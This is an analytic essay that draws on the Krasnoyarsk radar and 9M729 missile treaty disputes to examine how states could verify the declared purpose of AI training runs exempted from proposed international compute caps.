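# The Krasnoyarsk radar and 9M729 missile disputes as guides to judging the declared purpose of an AI training run

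## The two treaties, their compliance bodies and the AI case

Washington and Moscow had long compliance disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 cruise missile. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a large radar in Siberia in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 km, the distance at which the prohibition began. Both disputes were about which legal category an existing object belonged to.

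A similar dispute could arise over artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models, while exempting uses such as medicine. A state might then announce a run far above the cap and say it is for an exempt use. Other states would have to decide whether to believe this declared purpose, meaning the use a state says an object or activity is for. No such agreement is known to have been in force anywhere, so any lessons from the two older disputes are inferences by analogy.

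### What the treaties limited

An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars to find and track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972 to keep such defences small, on the reasoning that a country with no shield would not dare to strike first. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which has been inactive since 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, *ABM Treaty*. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice that it was leaving.

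Radars mattered because a large one takes years to build. A state could produce interceptors faster and store them out of sight, so a country planning a nationwide defence would have to start with its radars. But a large radar can also warn of an attack or follow satellites, and the negotiators did not want to prohibit either use. They instead required new early warning radars, which detect a missile attack soon enough for a state to respond, to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would not help to defend places in the interior, as the short history in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains.

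The INF Treaty, which the same two countries signed on 8 December 1987, required both to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km and never have any again. (A ballistic missile coasts along an arc for most of its flight, while a cruise missile flies on wings, like an aircraft.) The treaty text, reproduced in Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, gave them 18 months from 1 June 1988 to eliminate missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km and three years for the rest. It named the existing types, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The ban had no end date and also covered types not yet designed, so it applied to a Russian missile of the twenty-first century.

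### Watching compliance and arguing about it

The parties to the ABM Treaty relied on national technical means to verify compliance, which meant each state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment against them. Remote sensing suited the treaty fairly well, since a satellite can photograph a radar the size of a large building while it is still under construction.

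Truck-mounted missiles are harder to count from orbit, so the INF Treaty added inspections on the ground. The parties exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site, updated them every six months, and told each other when missiles moved. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction of missiles, made short-notice visits, and kept a permanent post at the gate of one missile plant in each country. The inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, after 13 years, so when the United States later raised concerns about the 9M729, it had no right under the treaty to inspect one.

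Each treaty also had a body for discussing complaints. The two governments set up the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. There they could raise compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", and supply information if they chose to. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had much the same role and met whenever either party asked. Both commissions consisted only of the parties' own delegates, and neither could overrule a party by vote or issue a ruling. A complaint ended when the accused state changed its conduct or the accuser was satisfied. If neither happened, a party could leave the treaty on six months' notice.

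According to the history that FAS publishes, in every case the United States raised in the first commission, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the American concern. Krasnoyarsk fits that description only loosely. American satellites found the radar in 1983. For most of the decade, the Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking satellites, despite repeated American findings that it violated the treaty. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

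Unlike the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the 9M729 dispute was never resolved. The United States announced in July 2014 that Russia had tested a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied any breach throughout, and the Special Verification Commission produced no settlement. The INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

### What a training run is

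Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A training run is one continuous use of computing power to set or change those weights. The computer makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

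Developers usually train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, is general, and for a language model it mostly means predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model for particular tasks such as answering questions or writing software. The result is often a general-purpose model that can do many kinds of task, including some its developer did not aim at. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour by hand, and Scher and colleagues describe its inner workings as effectively opaque to human observers. An inspector would therefore learn less about a model's purpose from a simple examination of its finished weights than an analyst would learn about a radar's purpose from a photograph showing which way it faces.

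The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. For language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments in the training data)

The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knows neither number can instead estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operators achieve 40 per cent of that, ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days, and sixteen chips would need about five years.

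People who want to limit AI development tend to propose caps on training compute because large runs need thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count. One such proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. They would prohibit clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. They would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low by present standards, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and offer the cap as a cautious guess.

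The cap is also a guess that would become outdated. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, after three years a run at the cap would reach a level of ability that had once taken 27 times as much computation, so they want to restrict some AI research as well as the size of runs.

### Why an agreement might exempt some uses

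A FLOP count measures how much computation a training run uses but doesn't show what the model is for. A cap would therefore block a large model for designing medicines along with a general-purpose model of the same size. The drafters intend to halt the growth of general ability while people go on building narrow, useful systems. They modeled their preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises all its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

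*Article IV*, a related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), spells out the exemption. It caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs at 10²³ FLOP. An international agency could authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote of the agreement's executive council. These could cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. Weather forecasting is not on the list, but it would be an obvious candidate for the "other activities".

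This is a purpose exception, a clause that allows something otherwise prohibited when it is for a named use. A state could not secure the exception just by declaring a run's purpose, because the council has to vote first. Somebody would still have to establish that the run was what the state said it was. In MIRI's version, as described in its *Summary* (2026), the developer of a run below the cap must report its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. Each government would therefore have a veto, which neither had in the old commissions, but there would still be no third party to decide if the two inspectors disagreed about a run's purpose.

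Other proposals rely less on prohibition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, recommends strict oversight of development above a compute threshold. A training run's purpose would still matter if some uses received lighter oversight, but a state would gain less from a false declaration than it would under a ban.

### International agreement on training in December 2026

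As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits training runs. This is an inference from the agreements and talks so far; no official announcement says so directly. The closest thing to an exception is the European Union's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not cap the size of a run.

The talks that matter most are between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI"). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides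 to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The aims he set out did not include a limit on training.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes even this understanding, which concerns the use of AI and not its training. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination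 against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but the other accounts do not support this and it deserves little weight. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue.

The United Nations has not filled the gap. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that countries meeting in Geneva on 21 November gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules. Those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human control, so even a strong accord would not have covered AI training. In an interview for Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the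 UN Foundation recalls that some developing countries in the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact suspected that "safety" was a way of denying them the technology. If that suspicion persists, any future cap on training would probably need generous exemptions to attract wide membership, and more exemptions would mean more declared purposes to check.

A cap does not seem imminent. According to VOA, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

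## Four grounds on which the treaties prohibited or allowed a thing

The ABM and INF treaties prohibited or allowed a radar or missile on four grounds: its capability (what it can do), its test record (what its owner has tested it doing), its placement (where it stands, which way it faces, what it is mounted on) and its purpose (what it is for). Each ground requires different evidence. For example, anyone with a satellite can photograph a radar's position, but the plans for using the radar are in its owner's files.

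Many clauses combine these grounds. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the INF Treaty to the Senate along with a State Department analysis of each article, lists three factors that brought a missile under the ban. It had to be ground-launched, be a weapon-delivery vehicle, and have a range of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty allowed an identical missile on a submarine. It also allowed a land-based rocket of the same range that carried scientific instruments, as long as nobody had tested or deployed that type to deliver a weapon.

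### Capability

A capability rule prohibits a thing for what it can do, whatever it is meant for. The INF Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987), had such a rule for cruise missiles. Article VII, paragraph 4, defined a cruise missile's range capability as the greatest distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before the fuel ran out, measured along the Earth's surface beneath its path. A ground-launched cruise missile with fuel for 2,000 km therefore had a range capability of 2,000 km, and the treaty prohibited it even if its owner had never flown it further than 400 km.

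Proving this from outside is difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that a cruise missile can change direction in flight and land well short of its limit, and that its maximum range depends on its altitude and route. A single observed flight therefore establishes little more than a minimum range. To estimate the maximum, an analyst also needs figures such as the missile's weight and fuel capacity. The owner has these in its design files, but the accuser has to obtain them through intelligence or work them out. According to Voice of America, the director of the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project argued that American evidence about the 9M729's range could only be indirect, such as detailed blueprints.

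The rule works worst for a missile with a range close to 500 km. Paragraph 4 does not specify the altitude or speed of the "standard design mode", so two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same missile's range is above or below the line. A demonstration flight would not settle the disagreement, because the owner could fill the tank only partway.

For radars, the ABM Treaty's negotiators chose a measure that outsiders could estimate more easily. They called it potential: the mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres. A radar that emits 30,000 W on average through an antenna of 100 square metres has a potential of

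30,000 × 100 = 3,000,000

In Agreed Statement F, one of the texts in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two governments set the limit at exactly this figure. They promised, with some exceptions, not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and so can follow many objects at once. The radar in the example would be legal, but one more watt would put it over the limit. The number came from an actual missile defence. Each side could have two large phased-array radars at the site defending its intercontinental missiles, and Agreed Statement B fixed the potential of the smaller one at three million. The limit therefore covered any phased-array radar stronger than one the negotiators already regarded as a serious part of a missile defence.

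An analyst can measure an antenna's area on a satellite photograph. Power is harder to measure because a radar emits nothing during construction, but for a very large antenna, the area is nearly enough to judge whether power multiplied by area reaches three million watt-square metres. An antenna of 80 by 100 metres covers 8,000 square metres, so it reaches that figure at an average of only 375 W, and nobody would build an antenna that large to run it on so little power.

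Capability alone could not separate the radars that the two governments wanted to keep from those they wanted to stop, because harmless radars need to be powerful too. In July 1970 the American delegation said that the Soviet Union's Hen House early warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. It did not ask the Soviet Union to remove them, but said that it would object to any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles protecting them. Article VI(a) of the ABM Treaty, in the text that FAS publishes, prohibits giving ordinary radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" but sets no numerical limit. On a strict reading, that would cover early warning radars, which Article VI(b) expressly allows.

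The INF Treaty had a similar problem with drones. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which could also describe an armed drone. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports Russia's later complaint that American armed drones fell under the ban.

### Test record

The same paragraph of the INF Treaty had a different rule for new ballistic missiles. It defined a missile's range capability as "the maximum range to which it has been tested", regardless of what its engineers thought it could do. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so the other side's sensors can measure how far it has flown, and both governments would normally have the evidence. That probably explains why the negotiators used the test record for ballistic missiles but not for cruise missiles,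 whose flights reveal much less about their range.

The rule depends on armies not wanting weapons they have never tested. The State Department's analysis for the Senate argued that the United States would probably detect any adequate flight-testing of a secretly built missile, and that a state would have less confidence in a missile it had not tested realistically. But a state willing to accept that uncertainty could build a missile able to fly 900 km, test it only to 480 km, and stay within the letter of paragraph 4.

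At hearings in 1988, senators raised the opposite trick, asking whether the Soviet Union could fly a new missile once beyond 5,500 km, where the INF ban ended, and then test it repeatedly at prohibited ranges. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, replied that a single flight beyond 5,500 km would make it a strategic missile, which the treaty did not cover. The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter. If the long flight used an unusual configuration, such as one warhead where the later tests used several, the missile could still count as a new intermediate-range type. The department did not make clear whether the Soviet Union agreed, and it confirmed that the missile would escape the ban if the configuration stayed the same.

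The ABM Treaty used the test record to stop a state from turning air defences into missile defences. Article II counts a radar as an ABM radar if a state built and deployed it for missile defence, or if it belongs to a type "tested in an ABM mode". Article VI(a) prohibits testing other equipment in an ABM mode, but the treaty does not define the phrase.

On 7 April 1972 the American delegation stated what it understood "tested in an ABM mode" to mean. A launcher would count if it was used to launch an ABM interceptor. An interceptor would count if it flew against a target that followed the flight path of a strategic missile, took part in a test of other ABM equipment at the same test range, or climbed to a height that made no sense for air defence. A radar would count if it took measurements of such a target during re-entry or took part in an ABM test. The statement was unilateral, and the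 Soviet Union had not accepted it.

The two sides agreed on a definition on 1 November 1978, in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*. A radar now counted in any of three cases:

- it had tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit;
- it had tracked and guided an interceptor;
- it had tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor.

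This definition was narrower than the American reading, since measuring a re-entering target was no longer enough by itself. It also excluded early warning radars, radars for tracking objects in outer space and radars for national technical means. A state accused over a test could therefore reply that the radar had one of those purposes, and the dispute would again be about purpose rather than test data.

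They were left out for a practical reason. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978), by the American member of the Commission, records the understanding that such radars can track strategic missiles in the course of their normal work. Tracking a warhead therefore did not show that a radar was part of a missile defence, and neither did a missile merely passing through another radar's view. The commissioners agreed to discuss unclear cases and settle them "on a mutually acceptable basis", so either side could refuse to settle. A radar still under construction has no test record, although under Article II an unfinished ABM radar counts as an ABM radar.

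#### One item as proof for a whole type

Evidence from a test can count against more than the item tested when a treaty also has type rules, which treat every item of a type alike once one has shown a prohibited feature. The simplest is paragraph 2 of the INF Treaty's Article VII, under which all missiles of a type count as intermediate-range if one of them is. Paragraph 7 applies the same reasoning to launchers that a state has tested for firing ground-launched missiles, and paragraph 8 to launchers that have held or fired a particular type of missile. The White House told the Senate that a parallel rule on weapon delivery was meant to let an accuser rely on evidence about one missile, without having to prove anything about the rest.

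The 1978 statement set a similar rule for radars. Once a state had tested a type of radar in an ABM mode, it could not deploy that type outside the permitted areas and test ranges "to carry out any functions", whatever new purpose it declared.

Paragraph 10 went further still for ballistic missiles kept in canisters. It counted a canister of the type used to launch an intermediate-range missile as a complete missile, unless the owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that no such missile was inside. The burden of proof fell on the government that could open the canister. No similar presumption applied to a cruise missile's range, although the owner had the best evidence there too.

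The type rules work poorly when the parties disagree over whether two things belong to the same type. The fifteen definitions in Article II don't include "type". When the United States installed a missile defence system called Aegis Ashore in Romania, it used a launcher similar to one that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from its warships. According to an analyst whom Voice of America consulted, Russia contended that the two launchers were "practically identical" and that the one on land therefore broke the treaty. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* gives the American reply that the land version might look like the one on a ship, but it lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment to launch a cruise missile, and nobody had ever tested it with a Tomahawk. Russia based its argument on the launcher's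 appearance, while the United States relied on the launcher's internal equipment and test record, which an outsider can't see in a photograph.

### Placement

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allows each party to build new early warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar placed this way can detect incoming missiles but cannot track them as they descend on cities in the middle of the country.

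Placement is the easiest of the four grounds to check. A satellite photograph shows where the radar stands and which way its antenna faces, often years before anyone switches it on, and the owner can't change either without rebuilding. Each side can get this evidence without the other's cooperation.

The wording still leaves room for argument. Article VI(b) does not specify how far the periphery extends from the border, although the negotiators set exact limits elsewhere. Article III, for example, confines the defence of a capital to a circle with a radius of 150 km and its radars to six complexes, each no more than 3 km across.

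A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only to radars "for early warning", a phrase that describes purpose. Even if an analyst proved that a radar stood far inland and faced the wrong way, the owner could answer that it was not an early warning radar, so Article VI(b) did not apply.

The INF Treaty used placement in two ways. While the two countries were destroying their intermediate-range missiles, the missiles were allowed only at listed sites or in transit between them, so having one anywhere else was itself a violation. The permanent ban also covered only land-based missiles, so a government could make a legal missile illegal by moving it from a ship to a truck, without altering the missile. A photograph of a missile on a truck would be strong evidence of ground basing, but a missile in a warehouse might be meant for either a ship or a truck.

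### Purpose

Agreed Statement F shows how a treaty can make legality depend on purpose alone. Its limit on powerful phased-array radars does not apply to the places and uses that Articles III, IV and VI of the treaty allow. The statement also exempts radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and those for use as national technical means. It sets no further condition on radars for these two uses, whether a limit on their location or number or a requirement to announce them.

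Suppose a phased-array radar with a potential of 30 million stands in the middle of a country and faces across its interior. Its legality depends on its purpose, although the building may be the same in each case. Article VI(b) prohibits the radar if it is for early warning, and Article III prohibits it if it is for guiding interceptors and lies outside the permitted areas. It is legal if it is for tracking satellites.

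The exceptions existed because both countries used large radars to track satellites and to watch each other's missile tests. A flat ban would have removed some of the sensors they needed to check compliance.

The best evidence of a radar's purpose is its design requirements, its operators' orders and its links to other military systems, all of which the owner holds. The accuser can only infer purpose from features such as location and direction, and the owner may have an innocent explanation for each. Purpose is hardest to judge when a radar can do two jobs. A radar powerful enough to track many satellites can usually track warheads too, since both travel through space. Even a true declaration might later become false, because the owner could give the radar a second job without any change visible from a satellite. An AI agreement that exempted training runs "for medicine" and set no further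 condition would probably have the same defect.

### Purposes tied to visible features or numbers

A purpose exception can set conditions as well as name permitted uses. Agreed Statement F only names the uses, but the INF Treaty's exceptions also attach conditions, some of which an outsider can check.

The loosest ground is in paragraph 3 of Article VII, which exempts any type of ballistic missile developed and tested "solely" to intercept objects that are not on the Earth's surface. The White House explained that this covered anti-satellite, anti-missile and air defence weapons. The word "solely" ties the missile's purpose to its test record, so one test against a target on the ground would end the exemption, and the other side might well observe that test. But an interceptor that could also hit ground targets would keep its exemption as long as nobody tested it in that role, unless the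 accuser could prove that its designers had intended it for both roles.

Paragraph 11 covers missiles for ships, submarines and aircraft, which engineers often find easier to test on land. A cruise missile that is "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" does not count as ground-launched if the state tests it at a test site, from a fixed launcher on land that is used only for tests and looks different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles. The intended use still matters and the accuser cannot see it, but a satellite can show whether the launcher is fixed and what it looks like. A state that fires the missile from a truck loses the exemption.

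These conditions all concern the launch, so they do little to show where the missile will end up. The American account of the 9M729 concerns this gap. Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said in *Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation* that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either set of flights could look lawful by itself, but together they would show a prohibited missile if the accuser could prove that both launchers had fired the same type.

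Paragraph 12 has the most conditions. It concerns booster rockets for research, which can fly as far as a banned missile and look much like one. Their launches did not count as prohibited missile tests as long as:

- their stages differed from those of the missiles that the treaty listed for destruction;
- the state used them only for research and development, to test objects other than the boosters themselves;
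- it had no more than 35 launchers for them at any one time;
- the launchers were fixed, above ground, and only at research sites listed in a memorandum attached to the treaty.

Each side also had to announce every such launch at least ten days ahead. Only the second condition is about purpose. Satellites could do much to check the others, which mattered because inspectors had no right to visit the research sites. The cap on launchers also limited the harm if a state lied about what its boosters were for, since the state would still have no more than 35 launchers, all fixed at known sites.

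Target rockets were a hard case for this clause. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia objected to the United States using targets "with characteristics similar to those of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles" in missile defence tests. A good target has to fly like the missile it imitates, so its flight alone can't show whether engineers are testing the interceptor or learning to build the missile.

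The ABM Treaty's commissioners wrote conditions of this kind in 1978 for instrumentation radars, which take measurements during weapons tests. The Agreed Statement of that year exempted these radars from the definition of testing in an ABM mode, but according to Buchheim it also limited where they could stand. A phased-array instrumentation radar with a potential above three million could stand only at an ABM test range. A weaker one that measured strategic missiles could also stand where such missiles came down in tests, and a weaker one that did not measure them could stand anywhere. A government that called a powerful inland radar an instrumentation radar would therefore have had to show that it stood at a test range, but Agreed Statement F still set no condition on where a radar for tracking satellites could stand.

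## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the claim that it was for tracking satellites

The radar stood near the village of Abalakovo and the town of Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region of central Siberia, and sources use all three names for it. American analysts found it on satellite photographs in July 1983, about halfway through its construction. From then on, the American and Soviet governments argued mainly about what it was for and hardly disputed its location, its size or the direction it faced.

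### Why the Soviet Union chose the site

In the late 1970s, Soviet early warning radars covered most of the directions from which American missiles could come, but not the north-east, from which submarines in the Pacific could fire. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the Soviet government approved a series of new radars in September 1979, including one at Yeniseysk. The Yeniseysk radar was to be a Daryal-U, a version of the large phased-array radar that NATO called Pechora.

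The radar's makers first recommended Norilsk, in the far north, and Yakutsk, in the east. The treaty would have allowed an early warning radar at either. The Ministry of Defence overruled them because of the cost. It expected one radar at Yeniseysk, further inland, to cover as much as two radars further out, and the site had a railway and a power supply nearby.

American officials worked out much of this at the time. In *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, a New York Times report (Gelb, 1985), government analysts say that Moscow had already built two stations in the tundra facing the northern Pacific and couldn't maintain them. Podvig's list of Soviet radars contains no such stations, so the story may be a garbled version of the two rejected sites. One official in the report added that the Soviet Union had built the radar near the Trans-Siberian railway and hoped to "pass it off as a space-tracker".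 The CIA similarly concluded in an internal paper of June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The agency declassified the paper in 2000.

The Soviet military called the site OS-3. The prefix OS marked space surveillance sites, while RO marked early warning sites. OS-1 and OS-2 were Mishelevka and Balkhash, and Podvig lists real space surveillance radars at both. An outsider who obtained the Soviet site list in 1983 would therefore have found support for the declared purpose, but the list would have been poor evidence because the ministry that chose the illegal site could also choose its name.

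### Why the radar needed an exception

The radar had two separate antennas, one to transmit and one to receive. Podvig gives the transmitting antenna as 30 by 40 metres. Its area gives the highest mean power at which the radar would have stayed within Agreed Statement F's limit of three million:

30 × 40 = 1,200 square metres

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 W

That is about as much power as an electric kettle uses, and far less than a radar needs to detect objects thousands of kilometres away. Using the size of the receiving antenna instead, which Podvig gives as 80 by 80 metres, would lower the figure to about 470 W.

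The radar stood outside the areas where the treaty allowed missile defences and their tests, and it was too far inland to be a lawful early warning radar. It could therefore be lawful only under the exceptions for tracking objects in outer space or for national technical means.

The Soviet Union claimed both exceptions. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a secret American report, which officials had leaked to the Washington Times, to describe the first exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar had "the specific mission of tracking objects in outer space" and would follow the flights and landings of crewed Soviet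 spacecraft. He said it would also help check that both sides met their obligations in space, a use that matched the exception for national technical means.

### What the American evidence could show

#### The inland site

The best estimate of the radar's distance from the nearest border, which is with Mongolia, is about 750 km, though sources differ widely. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American study of the satellite photographs, put the radar about 760 km north of that border. Gertz's "more than 450 miles" (about 725 km) and Gelb's "about 500 miles" (about 800 km) are close to this figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* gives "about 1,000 miles", but it also places Krasnoyarsk in Kazakhstan, so its geography is unreliable. Some histories give 3,000 km, which is far too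 much for the nearest border but is roughly the distance to the Arctic coast in the direction the radar faced.

On any of these figures, the radar was not on the periphery, so it was illegal if its purpose was early warning. The distance alone couldn't show that this was its purpose.

#### The direction it faced

The antennas pointed on a bearing of 40 degrees, roughly north-east, across eastern Siberia. Like the distance, this proved a breach only if the radar was for early warning. But the bearing was also evidence of the radar's purpose. Analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center noted that it filled the gap in the coverage of the other Soviet radars. An early warning planner would have had to choose a bearing close to this one, while a planner who wanted to track satellites could have chosen from many, so the match was unlikely to be a coincidence.

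#### The match with the Pechora radar

Ellis told Starodubov that the new radar had "numerous physical similarities" to others that the Soviet Union itself had identified as early warning radars. Photographic analysts thought the receiving antenna would probably reach 86 metres, the same height as at Pechora. The transmitting antenna was 37 metres high, compared with 56 at Pechora, but it matched the one at Sary-Shagan, the site that Podvig calls Balkhash. Podvig writes that the 1979 plan gave Balkhash and Yeniseysk the same later version of the design, which explains the difference from Pechora.

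The similarity was good evidence of what the radar could do but weaker evidence of its purpose, because radars of this family were used for both early warning and space surveillance. Podvig writes that the Soviet plan of 1972 gave early warning radars an important role in space surveillance and called for a network in which all of them would help determine satellites' orbits. The United States also used early warning radars this way. Experts pointed out to Gelb that one of them, Pave Paws, also tracked objects in space.

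#### The poor fit with satellite tracking

This was the only indicator that tested the declared purpose directly. Ellis replied that the radar's position and direction would not let it watch crewed Soviet spacecraft launch, enter orbit or land. American analysts calculated that it would not improve on the existing coverage of these flights, even in orbits inclined at up to 70 degrees to the equator. Ellis also said that the radar could not meaningfully help check American compliance with any agreement.

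The tilt of the antennas also suggested that the radar was for early warning. The photographic analysts compared it with the tilt of the Hen House radars, an older Soviet family that had both early warning and satellite-tracking versions. The early warning version's antennas leaned back 20 degrees and could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. The satellite-tracking version combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, so it could follow an object across the whole sky. The antennas at Abalakovo leaned back 20 degrees, like those at Pechora.

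The calculations refuted Starodubov's specific claim about crewed flights fairly well, if the leaked report gave them correctly. A vaguer claim would have been harder to refute. Some analysts told Gelb that the site and direction might be useful for tracking satellites the Soviet Union planned to launch later. A radar tilted towards the horizon can also follow some satellites as they rise, even if it loses them overhead. Agreed Statement F did not require a radar to be solely for tracking objects in space, so the Soviet Union could have argued that a radar with two purposes qualified because of one of them. The United States would have replied that Article VI(b) still prohibited an inland radar for early warning, whatever else it did.

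### The doubts of British and American analysts

British officials asked Washington for its intelligence on the radar and sent back a preliminary report at the end of January 1985. American officials who described the report to Gelb said the British found the Soviet explanation "plausible" and thought it "unlikely" that the radar was for "battle management", which was another American suspicion. Some American intelligence experts also thought nobody could rule out the Soviet explanation.

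The same British and American doubters believed that early warning was the radar's most likely purpose, which would still make it illegal. They thought only that the evidence left some room for another explanation, which was reasonable for a half-built radar of a type that could either give early warning or track satellites. The headline on Gelb's article made their view sound much more like a defence of Moscow than it was.

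Their stronger objection was to the claim that the radar was for battle management. A battle management radar tracks incoming warheads accurately enough to help interceptors hit them. Such a radar at Krasnoyarsk might be the first part of a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty existed to prevent. Senior American officials favoured this reading, arguing that an early warning radar so far inland made little sense because it would lose about 6 of the 22 minutes of warning the Soviet Union could expect of a submarine-launched missile. Twenty senators made the same argument in a 1988 letter to President Reagan, which is attached to a memorandum from his national security adviser, Powell, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. They added that the radar stood near Soviet missile fields and would have about ten times the power of each radar in an American missile defence planned in 1969.

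The argument from the lost minutes was risky for the United States because its best evidence of a violation was that the radar filled a gap in early warning, and its own officials were arguing that the radar was badly placed for early warning. The cost of building at Norilsk or Yakutsk explains why the Soviet military would still choose the Krasnoyarsk site for an early-warning radar. Sixteen minutes of warning from one affordable radar may have seemed better to it than 22 minutes from two radars that were expensive to build and supply.

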